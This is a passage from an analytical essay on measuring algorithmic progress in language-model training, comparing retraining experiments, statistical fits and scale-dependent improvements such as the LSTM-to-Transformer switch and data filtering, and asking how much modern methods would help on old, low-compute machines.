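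The gain depends on how much computing the training run uses. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10^25 FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10^25. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the gain is about 3.3. If the company instead used its 2026 methods to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match it, so the gain would be 2.5. For a 1985 computer, the relevant gain is the one for runs that computer could complete. It may be much lower than the published figures, because some important improvements save more in large runs than in small ones.

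The baseline also matters, because a 20-fold saving in computing over the recurrent networks of 2012 is a smaller achievement than the same saving over the Transformers of 2020.

Researchers have measured the savings in three ways: by retraining modern models until they match an old result, by tracking the least computing needed to reach a fixed score, and by fitting a statistical model to many published results.

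### Retraining to an old target

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI trained image recognition networks newer than AlexNet until each one matched its accuracy, and counted the FLOP this took. The most efficient network of 2019 needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet had needed in 2012, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) cites the result as one of the few earlier measurements of this kind in machine learning.

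An experiment of this kind keeps the task and the target fixed and counts operations directly, which leaves little room for error. Its usual drawback is that it measures the savings for a network as weak as AlexNet, which nobody still wanted in 2019. That is an advantage when studying old computers, which could have trained only weak models.

GPT-2 is the nearest equivalent in language. In 2019 OpenAI trained the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, for about a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, puts the cost at roughly $43,000. In July 2024 he trained a model of the same design in 24 hours on eight H100 chips, for $672. In January 2026 a model trained with his open-source program nanochat slightly exceeded GPT-2's average score on 22 tests after about three hours of training on eight H100s, for about $73.

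The cost fell almost 600-fold in seven years, but only a small part of that would help somebody with an old computer. The first drop, from $43,000 to $672, was a factor of 64. Karpathy hardly changed the network, and the saving came mainly from faster chips, cheaper rental, more efficient code and a shorter run. The second drop, from $672 to $73, was a factor of 9 on the same kind of machine and came mostly from better methods and better training text.

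The number of operations is a better guide. Eight H100s running for three hours at their rated 16-bit speed could perform at most 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, which MIT FutureTech assumes for such chips, they would perform 3.4 × 10^19. Dynomight estimated 10^21 FLOP for the original GPT-2, and a week on 32 TPU v3 chips at about 40% of their rated speed gives the same number. The compute-equivalent gain since 2019 is therefore at least 12-fold and probably nearer 30-fold.

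A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has produced a second series of re-runs, using the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants try to reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text as quickly as possible on eight H100s. The first run, in May 2024, took 45 minutes and used 10 billion tokens. By January 2025 the record run took just under three minutes and used 0.73 billion tokens, and later entries have shortened the time further. Between those two runs, time fell 15-fold and the amount of text fell 14-fold, while the computation per token stayed roughly the same. Nearly all of the speedup up to that point therefore came from using fewer FLOP.

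Some entries save time without saving FLOP. One computes the last layer with 8-bit numbers, which is faster on an H100 but would not have been on a Cray-1A. Other changes reduce the number of tokens the model needs and would help on any machine. An example is the optimiser Muon, which replaced Adam for most of the network in the third record.

By the 6ND rule, the January 2025 record took about 5.4 × 10^17 FLOP. That is a third of what AlexNet's two cards could have delivered in six days at full speed, so the re-run is relevant to 2012 as well as to 2025. It doesn't show how hard the methods were to find, since the public history leaves out the experiments that failed. The entrants optimised for one network size, one text and one target, so some of their tricks may not carry over to other runs.

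Matching one number also doesn't guarantee an equally good model. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (2026) describes building models at home that were the same size as the smallest GPT-2. After the same extra training on example instructions and answers, OpenAI's original consistently followed instructions better than the homemade models.

### Tracking the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score

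Retraining models takes a lot of work, and many developers keep their methods secret. Researchers can instead choose a test score and find the model from each year that reached it with the least training compute. How fast that minimum falls gives an estimate of the yearly gain.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined the compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, after subtracting what a model would get by guessing. Among major developers, the compute needed fell 50-fold between January 2023 and early 2025, from about 1.3 × 10^23 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP. With smaller developers included, it fell 8,000-fold. This result is a weak basis for an estimate because it changes by a factor of 160 depending on which developers are included.

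Epoch AI's 2026 review of software progress found the same sensitivity elsewhere. Each trend line usually rests on a handful of models, so one unusual model can change its slope. Some lines imply that the compute needed falls 30,000-fold in a year, and one implies a fall of about 240 million-fold (5^12). The review treats these as outliers.

The review also makes a simpler comparison between GPT-3, from 2020, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher on MMLU. The review converts this difference into a 2- to 5-fold gain in compute efficiency per year, using the relation between compute and MMLU scores among other GPT models. Over five years, this compounds to between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

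Test scores can overstate the gain, because developers choose training text that resembles popular tests. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is a more serious problem for historical estimates. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Even if a laboratory in 1995 had known about distillation, it would have had no larger model to distill.

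### Fitting a statistical model to published results

Ho and colleagues used the published record as a whole. They collected results for over 400 language models on three standard texts (two sets of Wikipedia articles and the Penn Treebank, a collection made up largely of newspaper text). For 231 of them they knew the loss, the publication date, the number of parameters and the amount of training text. They then fitted Hoffmann's scaling law with one change. In place of N and D they put an effective number of parameters and an effective number of tokens, which grow with the year Y:

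N_eff = N × e^(p(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(q(Y − Y0))

Y0 is a reference year. The rates p and q measure how quickly methods improve at using parameters and text, respectively. Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows at the rate p + q even without more chips. The compute needed for a given loss therefore halves every ln 2/(p + q) years.

The fit compares models from different years. If a 2020 model has the same loss as a 2016 model that had more parameters and more training text, p and q account for the difference. If a model has a lower loss than others from the same year, the formula attributes the difference only to its size and the amount of training text.

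Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula. They left the irreducible loss E out of most of them because the data were too noisy to estimate it. They judged each version by leaving out a model, fitting the formula to the rest and predicting the missing result. The version they chose explains about 91% of the variation and gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They also found that growth in compute contributed more than better methods to the fall in loss over the period.

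Later authors usually quote the total gain from 2012 to 2023 as about 22,000-fold, which corresponds to a little over ten years at one halving every 8.4 months. The uncertainty in the halving time also compounds, so the gain over ten years could be about 340-fold at 14.3 months per halving or about 100-million-fold at 4.5 months.

The formula also assumes that a year's methods save the same factor for tiny and huge models. Ho and colleagues tested versions in which the scaling exponents change over time, which makes the saving depend on model size. These explained 88% to 91% of the variation, almost as much as the chosen version. The published results therefore don't show whether the saving is the same at every size or greater for larger models, so the 22,000-fold total can't be assumed to hold for a model small enough for an old machine.

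The economist Parker Whitfill has raised a deeper objection. The formula assumes that all developers in a given year had the same methods, when some had better methods than others. If the quality of a developer's methods is correlated with its budget, the fit can't separate their effects. For example, if the developers with the biggest budgets also had the best methods, the fit would overestimate the effect of compute and underestimate progress in methods. It would do the opposite if small models were published mainly when their methods were unusually good.

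According to Epoch AI's review, the true rate could be up to nine times slower than the published one if Whitfill's argument is right. The reviewer, who also worked on the 2024 paper, calls the argument a potentially devastating rebuttal. Slowing the exponential rate ninefold would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to 6.3 years and reduce the ten-year gain from about 20,000-fold to 3-fold. A 3-fold gain seems too low, because the GPT-2 re-runs found a gain of at least 12-fold in seven years, although most of it came in the later years. But the published data don't rule out a large part of the correction.

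Mertens and colleagues' main analysis partly addresses this problem by giving each developer its own efficiency. They took 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and explained each model's MMLU-Pro score by its training compute, release period and developer, attributing the remainder to the individual model. They measured scores as the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, which rises by 0.79 for every tenfold increase in compute. Any other effect on the score can therefore be converted into an equivalent change in compute. For example, if the log-odds rose by 0.69 over a period at equal compute, the improvement is equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute.

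That was the shared gain they found between the first period, centred on early 2023, and the last, centred on late 2024. The differences between developers were larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as the small developers used as the baseline, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. Within a single company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

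These gaps leave "today's methods" rather loosely defined. An imaginary laboratory with all of Microsoft's knowledge would do much better than one with only common knowledge. But Microsoft's small Phi models learned largely from text written by bigger models, and the factor of 60 leaves out the compute used for those bigger models. Some of that saving would therefore have been out of reach for anyone without a bigger model.

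Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold between the best model of their first period and the best of their last. Better methods mattered mostly for small models, where they let developers match earlier scores with less computing.

### Yearly rates compared

The estimates are easier to compare as yearly factors. The yearly factor for GPT-2 is the 12- to 29-fold gain spread over seven years. The one for Mertens and colleagues is based on an assumed gap of about 20 months between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

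| Source | Years | Method | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 2012–2019 | retraining, images | 1.7× |
| GPT-2 re-runs | 2019–2026 | retraining, text | 1.4–1.6× |
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023 | statistical fit | 2.7× (1.8–6.3×) |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared gain | 2023–2024 | statistical fit | about 3.5× |
| Epoch AI, GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b | 2020–2025 | equal compute | 2–5× |
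| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | recent | judgement | 10× (2–50×) |

The published estimates that Epoch AI collected range from 1.1 to 300 times per year, so those in the table are fairly moderate. The collection's author gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That guess includes the later stages of training, which most of the other estimates leave out or only partly capture. The author doubts that new algorithms alone could explain a gain that large. GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 are broadly similar networks released almost six years apart, yet a factor of 10 a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient.

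Both retraining results are lower than all the central estimates from published scores. Over seven years, Ho's rate would give about a 1,000-fold gain for GPT-2, and even the slow end of the interval would give about 60-fold, compared with 12- to 29-fold from counting operations. Part of the gap comes from the baseline, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer and Ho's period includes the change from recurrent networks. But the re-runs also used a fixed, small scale, as a run on an old computer would have, so for a machine that could deliver 10^18 or 10^20 FLOP, a gain of a few tens over the methods of 2019 has better support than one in the thousands.

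### The loss records of OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of these estimates end before 2026, when methods may have begun to improve faster. The main evidence for this is the companies' own measurements of pretraining loss (the loss of the raw predictor, before any later training). OpenAI published its measurements on 22 November 2026, and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed test set. Newer models have gone below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses can't be compared with the 3.49 for the 10^18 FLOP example, because the test set is OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than prose.

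Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration by drawing two straight lines through the results of the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, the evaluation group where Cotra and Denain work, now gives a range of about four to ten.

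Anthropic followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes its own models' loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. OpenAI's curve had been fairly flat before the bend, while Anthropic's had kept falling. The companies used different test texts, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

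One explanation for the bend in the curve is that better methods began to arrive much faster in 2026. gw, a writer on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) for a more ordinary explanation, which gw calls the "null hypothesis to beat". It was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. The bend coincides with a base model nicknamed Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company solved its problems around March 2026, applied its accumulated improvements together, and then used computing capacity it already had for one or more larger runs.

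The catch-up account fits the Anthropic curve well, since a company without the long stall should show a weaker bend. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 took about four years, an average of a little under 0.06 a year. If 2026 made up for lost time, that average is a better measure of the pace of progress than either of METR's two slopes.

The bend could also come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Another criticism is that newer models train on more code and so do better on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models with published parameters on code, on web text and on a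 mixture of other writing. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which suggests the choice of code didn't matter much, at least for those models.

None of this gives us a compute-equivalent gain, because neither company's curve includes the training compute of each model. Even a rough estimate depends heavily on E, the floor that the loss can't go below. In Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the scaling law, the part of the loss above E is inversely proportional to about the 0.18th power of compute when compute is divided well between model size and training data. Nobody has published E for OpenAI's code test, but it must be below the 0.68 to 0.70 that OpenAI expects to reach. If the test results followed the same scaling pattern, going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take about 3 times as much effective compute with an E of 0.3, and about 22 times as much with an E of 0.65.

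The next step would be to divide by the growth in actual compute. If OpenAI had spent ten times as many FLOP on the newer model, its methods would have got worse in the first case and become about twice as efficient in the second. When Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits for loss, he mentioned the floor as one of the difficulties, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

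OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the training compute behind each point, or by training a small model with its 2026 methods and comparing it with an old model trained with the same amount of compute. The comparison would be more useful for judging what old computers could have done.

Models with published parameters allow somewhat better comparisons between companies, because anyone can measure their loss on the same text. The AI company Magic did so for several of them. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic reports a more than tenfold gain for its own methods and puts the gain of the Chinese model Kimi K3 over its predecessor, Kimi K2, at 2.5 times. These gains are large for such recent baselines, and they suggest that the slow yearly rate from the GPT-2 re-runs does not describe large models in 2026.

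### Gains that do not appear in the loss

Since 2024, much of the improvement in AI models has come from training that leaves the loss almost unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, such as mathematics or programming, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. Models trained this way write long reasoning before they answer. This helps them solve problems, but it doesn't make them better at predicting other people's text.

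Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Techkoll, Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic also raised capability greatly while hardly changing the loss.

Ivanov estimated how fast models improve when their loss stays the same, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, from its loss and release date. At equal loss, a model released a year later scored 6.9 points higher. The best models with published parameters improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) came from improvements that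 loss doesn't measure.

Other evidence supports a link with reasoning training. In a study of whether progress has sped up, Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster in the same few months that developers adopted heavier reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Only an index based on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but the frontier as a whole did not speed up twice. This would make sense if Anthropic had scaled up its reasoning training later than OpenAI.

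In a preliminary research note, METR has since hypothesized that this may explain why, in the 2026 data, neither its own capability index nor Epoch AI's bends where OpenAI's loss does. METR's researchers argue that models differ in how well they use additional output, and that progress in that skill can raise test scores while the loss barely changes. OpenAI's models seem to have relied on the two kinds of progress in different proportions at different times.

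A reasoning model's improved answers require extra computing every time, because a token of reasoning takes as much computing as a token of the answer. On a Cray-2 at benchmark speed, the 91-million-parameter model that could be trained with 10^18 FLOP would take about 13 seconds to write a 100-token answer. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning first would add another 21 minutes, on a machine that cost at least $12 million. Training would also take about a third more arithmetic, because the model has to write its own practice material.

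It is also doubtful that reinforcement learning would help such a small model, because the method can only strengthen successes, and a model that never solves a problem has none. The smallest model in Ivanov's sample had 8 billion parameters, almost 90 times as many as the one on the imaginary Cray-2.

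## What the savings consist of and why they shrink on small machines

Reinforcement learning is an extreme example of a method that needs a large model to be useful. Some methods that lower the loss itself are milder examples, saving little computing in a small training run and a great deal in a large one. Researchers call these methods scale-dependent improvements.

### Why a gain can grow with compute

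Take an old and a new training method, and give each the best split between model size and text. The loss of both falls towards the same floor, E. Suppose the part above the floor, the excess loss, follows a power law in training compute C:

old method: L − E = a × C^(−p)

new method: L − E = b × C^(−q)

The constants a and b set the height of the two curves, while p and q set how steeply they fall. If p and q are equal, the new method saves the same factor at every budget. If q is greater than p, the saving changes. An old-method run with C FLOP has an excess loss of a × C^(−p), and the new method matches it with a smaller budget, C′, for which b × C′^(−q) = a × C^(−p). Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

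gain = (a/b)^(1/q) × C^(1 − p/q)

Because p/q is less than 1, the gain rises with C. At a small enough budget, the gain is below 1 and the old method is better.

In this formula C is the budget of the old method. An old computer running modern software poses the reverse problem, because the machine fixes the budget of the new method and the unknown is how much the old method would have needed to do as well. The same two curves then give

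gain = (a/b)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

where C is what the new method spends. This version is the one to use for effective compute. Wherever the new method is ahead, it gives a higher number for the same C, so a published gain means little unless one knows whose budget it refers to.

### Component by component

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which methods could account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023. They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A model with that loss is weak, with a perplexity of about 200, and by the usual rule it takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP to train.

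The largest saving, 87%, came from moving normalisation from the end of each block to the beginning. Normalisation rescales the numbers passing through the network. A saving of 87% means that the older version needed 1.87 times as much compute. The AdamW optimiser, a close relative of Adam, saved 67% over gradient descent with momentum. Rotary encoding, a way of telling the network how far apart two tokens are, saved 44% over the method in the original Transformer. A newer activation function, the curve a network applies to its numbers between matrix multiplications, saved 17%. The choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

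These savings do not multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components at once to imitate a 2017 Transformer, they measured a 1.33-fold loss of efficiency, while multiplying the individual results predicted 3.55-fold. From an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the measured gain was 7.9-fold, while multiplication predicted 21.7-fold. They explain the gap by the way components are designed to work together, and compare it to a modern car with a Model T engine, which might run worse than a Model T did. Removing one component from a network designed around it therefore exaggerates what that component contributed. The measured figures are somewhat uncertain, since reading them from individual training curves instead of fitted lines gives 2.7-fold for the four components and 5.9-fold for the change from LSTM to modern Transformer.

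They couldn't test some methods well at this size, so they combined the 7.9-fold saving with rough estimates from other papers: threefold for better training text, 1.6-fold for tokenizers, and twofold for mixture-of-experts. A mixture-of-experts network has many alternative sub-networks in each layer and sends each token through only a few of them, so it can have more parameters without more arithmetic per token. Even if none of these savings overlap, they multiply to only about 76-fold, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

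### From the LSTM to the Transformer

The missing factor could come from methods that save more in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, with 40 tokens per parameter. They tuned the learning rate for each type of network and fitted power laws to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above, with a loss floor of 1.9. The fits gave a = 39.7 and p = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and q = 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

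The two curves drift apart. At a loss of 5.3 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Putting the fitted constants into the formulas gives the following gains:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain if the old method has this budget | Gain if the new method has this budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 4 | 6 |
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 91 |
| 10^21 | 180 | 1,300 |

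The exponents are rounded to three decimals, which is enough to change the lower rows noticeably. The fit for the imitation 2017 Transformer, whose exponent is 0.089, gives 62 instead of 91 at 10^18 FLOP and 600 instead of 1,300 at 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues regard the two Transformers as having practically the same slope, so the post-2017 components look like a fixed saving. The choice between AdamW and gradient descent also looks like one. Only the change from LSTM to Transformer clearly altered the slope.

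Extrapolated to less compute, the same fits predict that the two networks would perform equally well at about 10^13 FLOP, which a Cray-1A could complete in roughly a day at its benchmark speed. That is well below the range of the fits, so the exact crossing point is unreliable, but a crossing somewhere is plausible. Droppo and Elibol (2021) saw one in speech modeling, as described in *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*. They trained networks on 23,000 hours of voice commands to predict the next moments of recorded speech, and found that the LSTM was better at small sizes but the Transformer improved faster. Halving the excess loss took about 64 times as much compute with the LSTM and 34 times with the Transformer.

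The slopes probably differ because of how the networks use earlier text. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as Transformers did but fell behind on later ones. A small Transformer may not be good enough to exploit its direct access to earlier words, and the short passages that save memory on an old machine would have reduced its advantage further.

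### Dividing compute between size and text

The other scale-dependent improvement that Gundlach and colleagues identify is the switch from the 2020 scaling rule of Kaplan and colleagues to the Chinchilla rule. The 2020 rule puts most extra compute into a larger model, while the Chinchilla rule increases model size and the amount of training text together.

At 10^21 FLOP, the 2020 rule prescribes about 7.7 billion parameters and only 22 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter. A rule of twenty tokens per parameter would give 2.9 billion parameters and 58 billion tokens. The two rules agree at about 10^19 FLOP and diverge above that, so the compute wasted by following the 2020 rule grows with the budget. To measure this waste, Gundlach and colleagues assumed Hoffmann's formula was correct, found the loss for a model built to the 2020 rule, and calculated the smallest budget that could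 have reached the same loss. Their equation gives a gain of 1.1 at 10^18 FLOP, 1.8 at 10^21 and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22.

However, they used Hoffmann's original constants. With the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, the gains are about 1.1, 1.5 and 2.4. It is also unclear how many developers followed the 2020 rule. Either way, a laboratory with 10^18 FLOP would have gained almost nothing from this discovery. Hoffmann's formula gives larger gains again far below 10^18 FLOP, because the 2020 rule makes models too small there, but the formula isn't reliable for such tiny networks.

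### The total at 2023 budgets

By 2023, notable models used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Extending the fitted lines that far, Gundlach and colleagues get a total gain over the LSTM of about 3,360-fold. This is the product of three gains: 352-fold from moving from LSTMs to Transformers built to the 2020 rule, 3.7-fold from switching to the Chinchilla rule, and 2.6-fold from everything else, including an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts. The first two gains depend on scale, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the same calculation gives a total gain of only about 20-fold.

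The 3,360-fold total is a gain at the new method's budget. It falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Tokenizers, better text, small unlisted methods or an error in the slopes might explain the difference.

The total depends most on the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while holding the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The near agreement with Ho and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison between small and large budgets holds across this range, since even 485 is far above 20.

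### How the baseline changes the rate of progress

Because the savings depend on scale, a developer's methods can appear to improve every year even if the developer invents nothing. Suppose a developer trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer each year on a growing budget. Compared with an LSTM, the developer's methods appear to improve by 63% a year, because the gap widens as the budget grows. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, they don't improve at all, since Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts saves the same factor of two at every scale.

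A rate of "threefold per year" can thus describe either a stream of inventions or a single invention used on ever larger computers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes a related complaint about three estimates that all imply a halving time of six to eight months. The estimates don't independently confirm one another, because two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model, which has fallen largely through distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes the same yearly gain at 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP and says the data are too thin to test this assumption.

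The effect is smaller when the baseline is recent. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods with those of a few months earlier, when budgets were similar, so their internal figures would be only slightly inflated. An estimate for 1985 or 2005 could be inflated more, because it compares methods decades apart, on budgets many orders of magnitude below those at which most researchers measure them.

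Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* did the calculation for a fixed amount of compute, using an earlier version of the Gundlach fits. The gain from 2017 to 2025 was 21,400-fold when compute grew as it did historically, but 155-fold when every run was held at 10^18 FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain came from the Transformer.

### Methods that help at any size

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed sorting methods into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly in large runs, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated compute-dependent gains of 20- to 50-fold for the Transformer, 7- to 11-fold for mixture-of-experts, and about 5- to 7-fold for sparse attention, in which each token is compared with only some of the earlier ones. The compute-independent methods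 gave much smaller gains, about 1.7-fold each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation.

The Transformer figure comes from the training compute of translation systems in the original 2017 paper, and its upper end compares the Transformer with an ensemble, a group of models working together. An ensemble uses a lot of compute to reach its score, so 50-fold is probably too high for those budgets.

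They then trained GPT-2-style networks of about 50 and 110 million parameters, each for 50,000 steps, with one method added at a time:

| Method added | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |

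Multi-query attention saves memory when a trained model generates text. FlashAttention rearranges the attention calculation to suit the memory of a graphics card, which shortened training by a fifth to a third without reducing the number of operations. A Cray lacks that kind of memory, so it would not get this speedup.

The experiment supports the claim that some popular methods hurt small models. It gives less support to the idea of compute-independent gains, because those fell by between a quarter and a half when the network roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the results for the other group are inconsistent. For example, sparse attention in the larger network has a reported gain below 1, even though it reached a clearly lower loss than the unmodified model (3.42 against 3.54). The results in the first column are the useful ones for somebody with an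 old computer, since two simple changes and a rearranged calculation cut the compute needed more than threefold.

Mixture-of-experts may be less suited to such a machine than the fixed factor of two suggests. Forethought cites later studies that estimate a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10^20, both rising with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if the gain does rise with compute, it must be smaller in small runs. A mixture-of-experts network also needs more memory for the same amount of arithmetic, and a machine like the Cray-1A did not have that memory.

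### Better models or better text

All of this leaves the training text fixed. Epoch AI suspects that most recent gains came from better text rather than better algorithms, and an experiment published in September 2026 tested this directly. The researchers took one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on the combinations with compute budgets of up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which a trained classifier had filtered.

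At 10^19 FLOP, the newer recipe alone gave a 3.7-fold gain and the newer text alone gave a 12.0-fold gain. Changing both gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, compared with 44-fold if the two gains had multiplied. The researchers called the effects mostly independent because adding a model effect to a text effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. However, effects that add up in test scores can still overlap when converted into compute, as these did.

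The measured gain from better text also depends on the test. Loss is not a fair way to compare models trained on different collections, so the researchers used ten relatively easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. A filter that favours clear, educational prose will help more with such questions than with predicting text in general. The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes patents, computer code and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the older OpenWebText, which suggests that training on text resembling the questions raises scores. Gundlach and colleagues, who were trying to explain improvements in loss, estimated that better text contributed no more than about threefold. The two results therefore conflict less than they seem to, and the 12-fold figure should be applied only to exam-style scores.

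The researchers expected different numbers in larger runs, for two reasons. First, many model improvements keep large runs from breaking down or help with long passages, and a run of 10^19 FLOP tests neither. Second, careful text selection matters most to a small model, because it has little capacity for useless text, while a large model can take in almost everything. Aggressive filtering also leaves so little text that a large model has to reread it dozens of times.

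*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) reports such a reversal. They took 670 million tokens of raw web text, made five filtered versions, and trained models of different sizes on each for many passes. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on raw text did worse than those trained on almost every filtered version and showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters and above, training on raw text gave better results than all five filtered versions after enough passes. For the full 240-trillion-token collection, they predict that raw text could become the better choice at around 10^30 FLOP, which is far more computation than older computers could do. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports the same pattern for models trained on pictures with captions, where keeping only the best 10–20% of the data worked best for short runs and worst for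 long ones.

Text selection is therefore the one large gain that probably gets bigger on a small machine, but it requires a large supply of raw text. The strictest filter that Mohri and colleagues tested kept 2.1% of the raw text, so a laboratory using it would have needed to collect nearly fifty times as much text as it trained on.

This may also explain why Mertens and colleagues found the largest effects of technical progress in smaller models, which seems to contradict the claim that the savings shrink on small machines. The developers of those models could use enormous collections of text and text written by larger models.

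### Objections to the scale-dependence result

Epoch AI mainly objects that the Gundlach study extrapolates from tiny experiments across about five orders of magnitude. By the usual rule for estimating compute, the largest LSTM run took about 10^17 FLOP, so even the 29-fold gap at a loss of 4.4 seems to need a short extension of the LSTM's curve. Extrapolation is a serious problem for the 3,360-fold total but a minor one for old computers. Budgets of 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP are close to those of the experiments, and 10^18 is only about ten times the largest LSTM run.

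The LSTM may also have been badly tuned. Gundlach and colleagues checked that one layer beat two at every size and that the LSTM did better without dropout, an old safeguard against memorising the training text. They concede that better settings may exist, because researchers spent years learning to scale Transformers and put hardly any effort into scaling LSTMs. They also followed 2017 practice in training the LSTM on only 32 tokens at a time, and this may have kept it from learning longer connections.

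Two other projects show how much of the Transformer's advantage a better recurrent network can recover. *The Languini Kitchen* (2023) put a simplified LSTM inside the framework of a Transformer, with the same normalisation and intermediate layers, and trained both models on books. The recurrent network reached a perplexity (adjusted for token length) of 2.215 with 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, while the Transformer reached 2.197 with 1.5 × 10^18. These results don't support the paper's claim that the recurrent network overtook the Transformer after about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, but they put the Transformer's compute saving at only about twofold, compared with 60- to 90-fold over the older LSTM at a similar budget.

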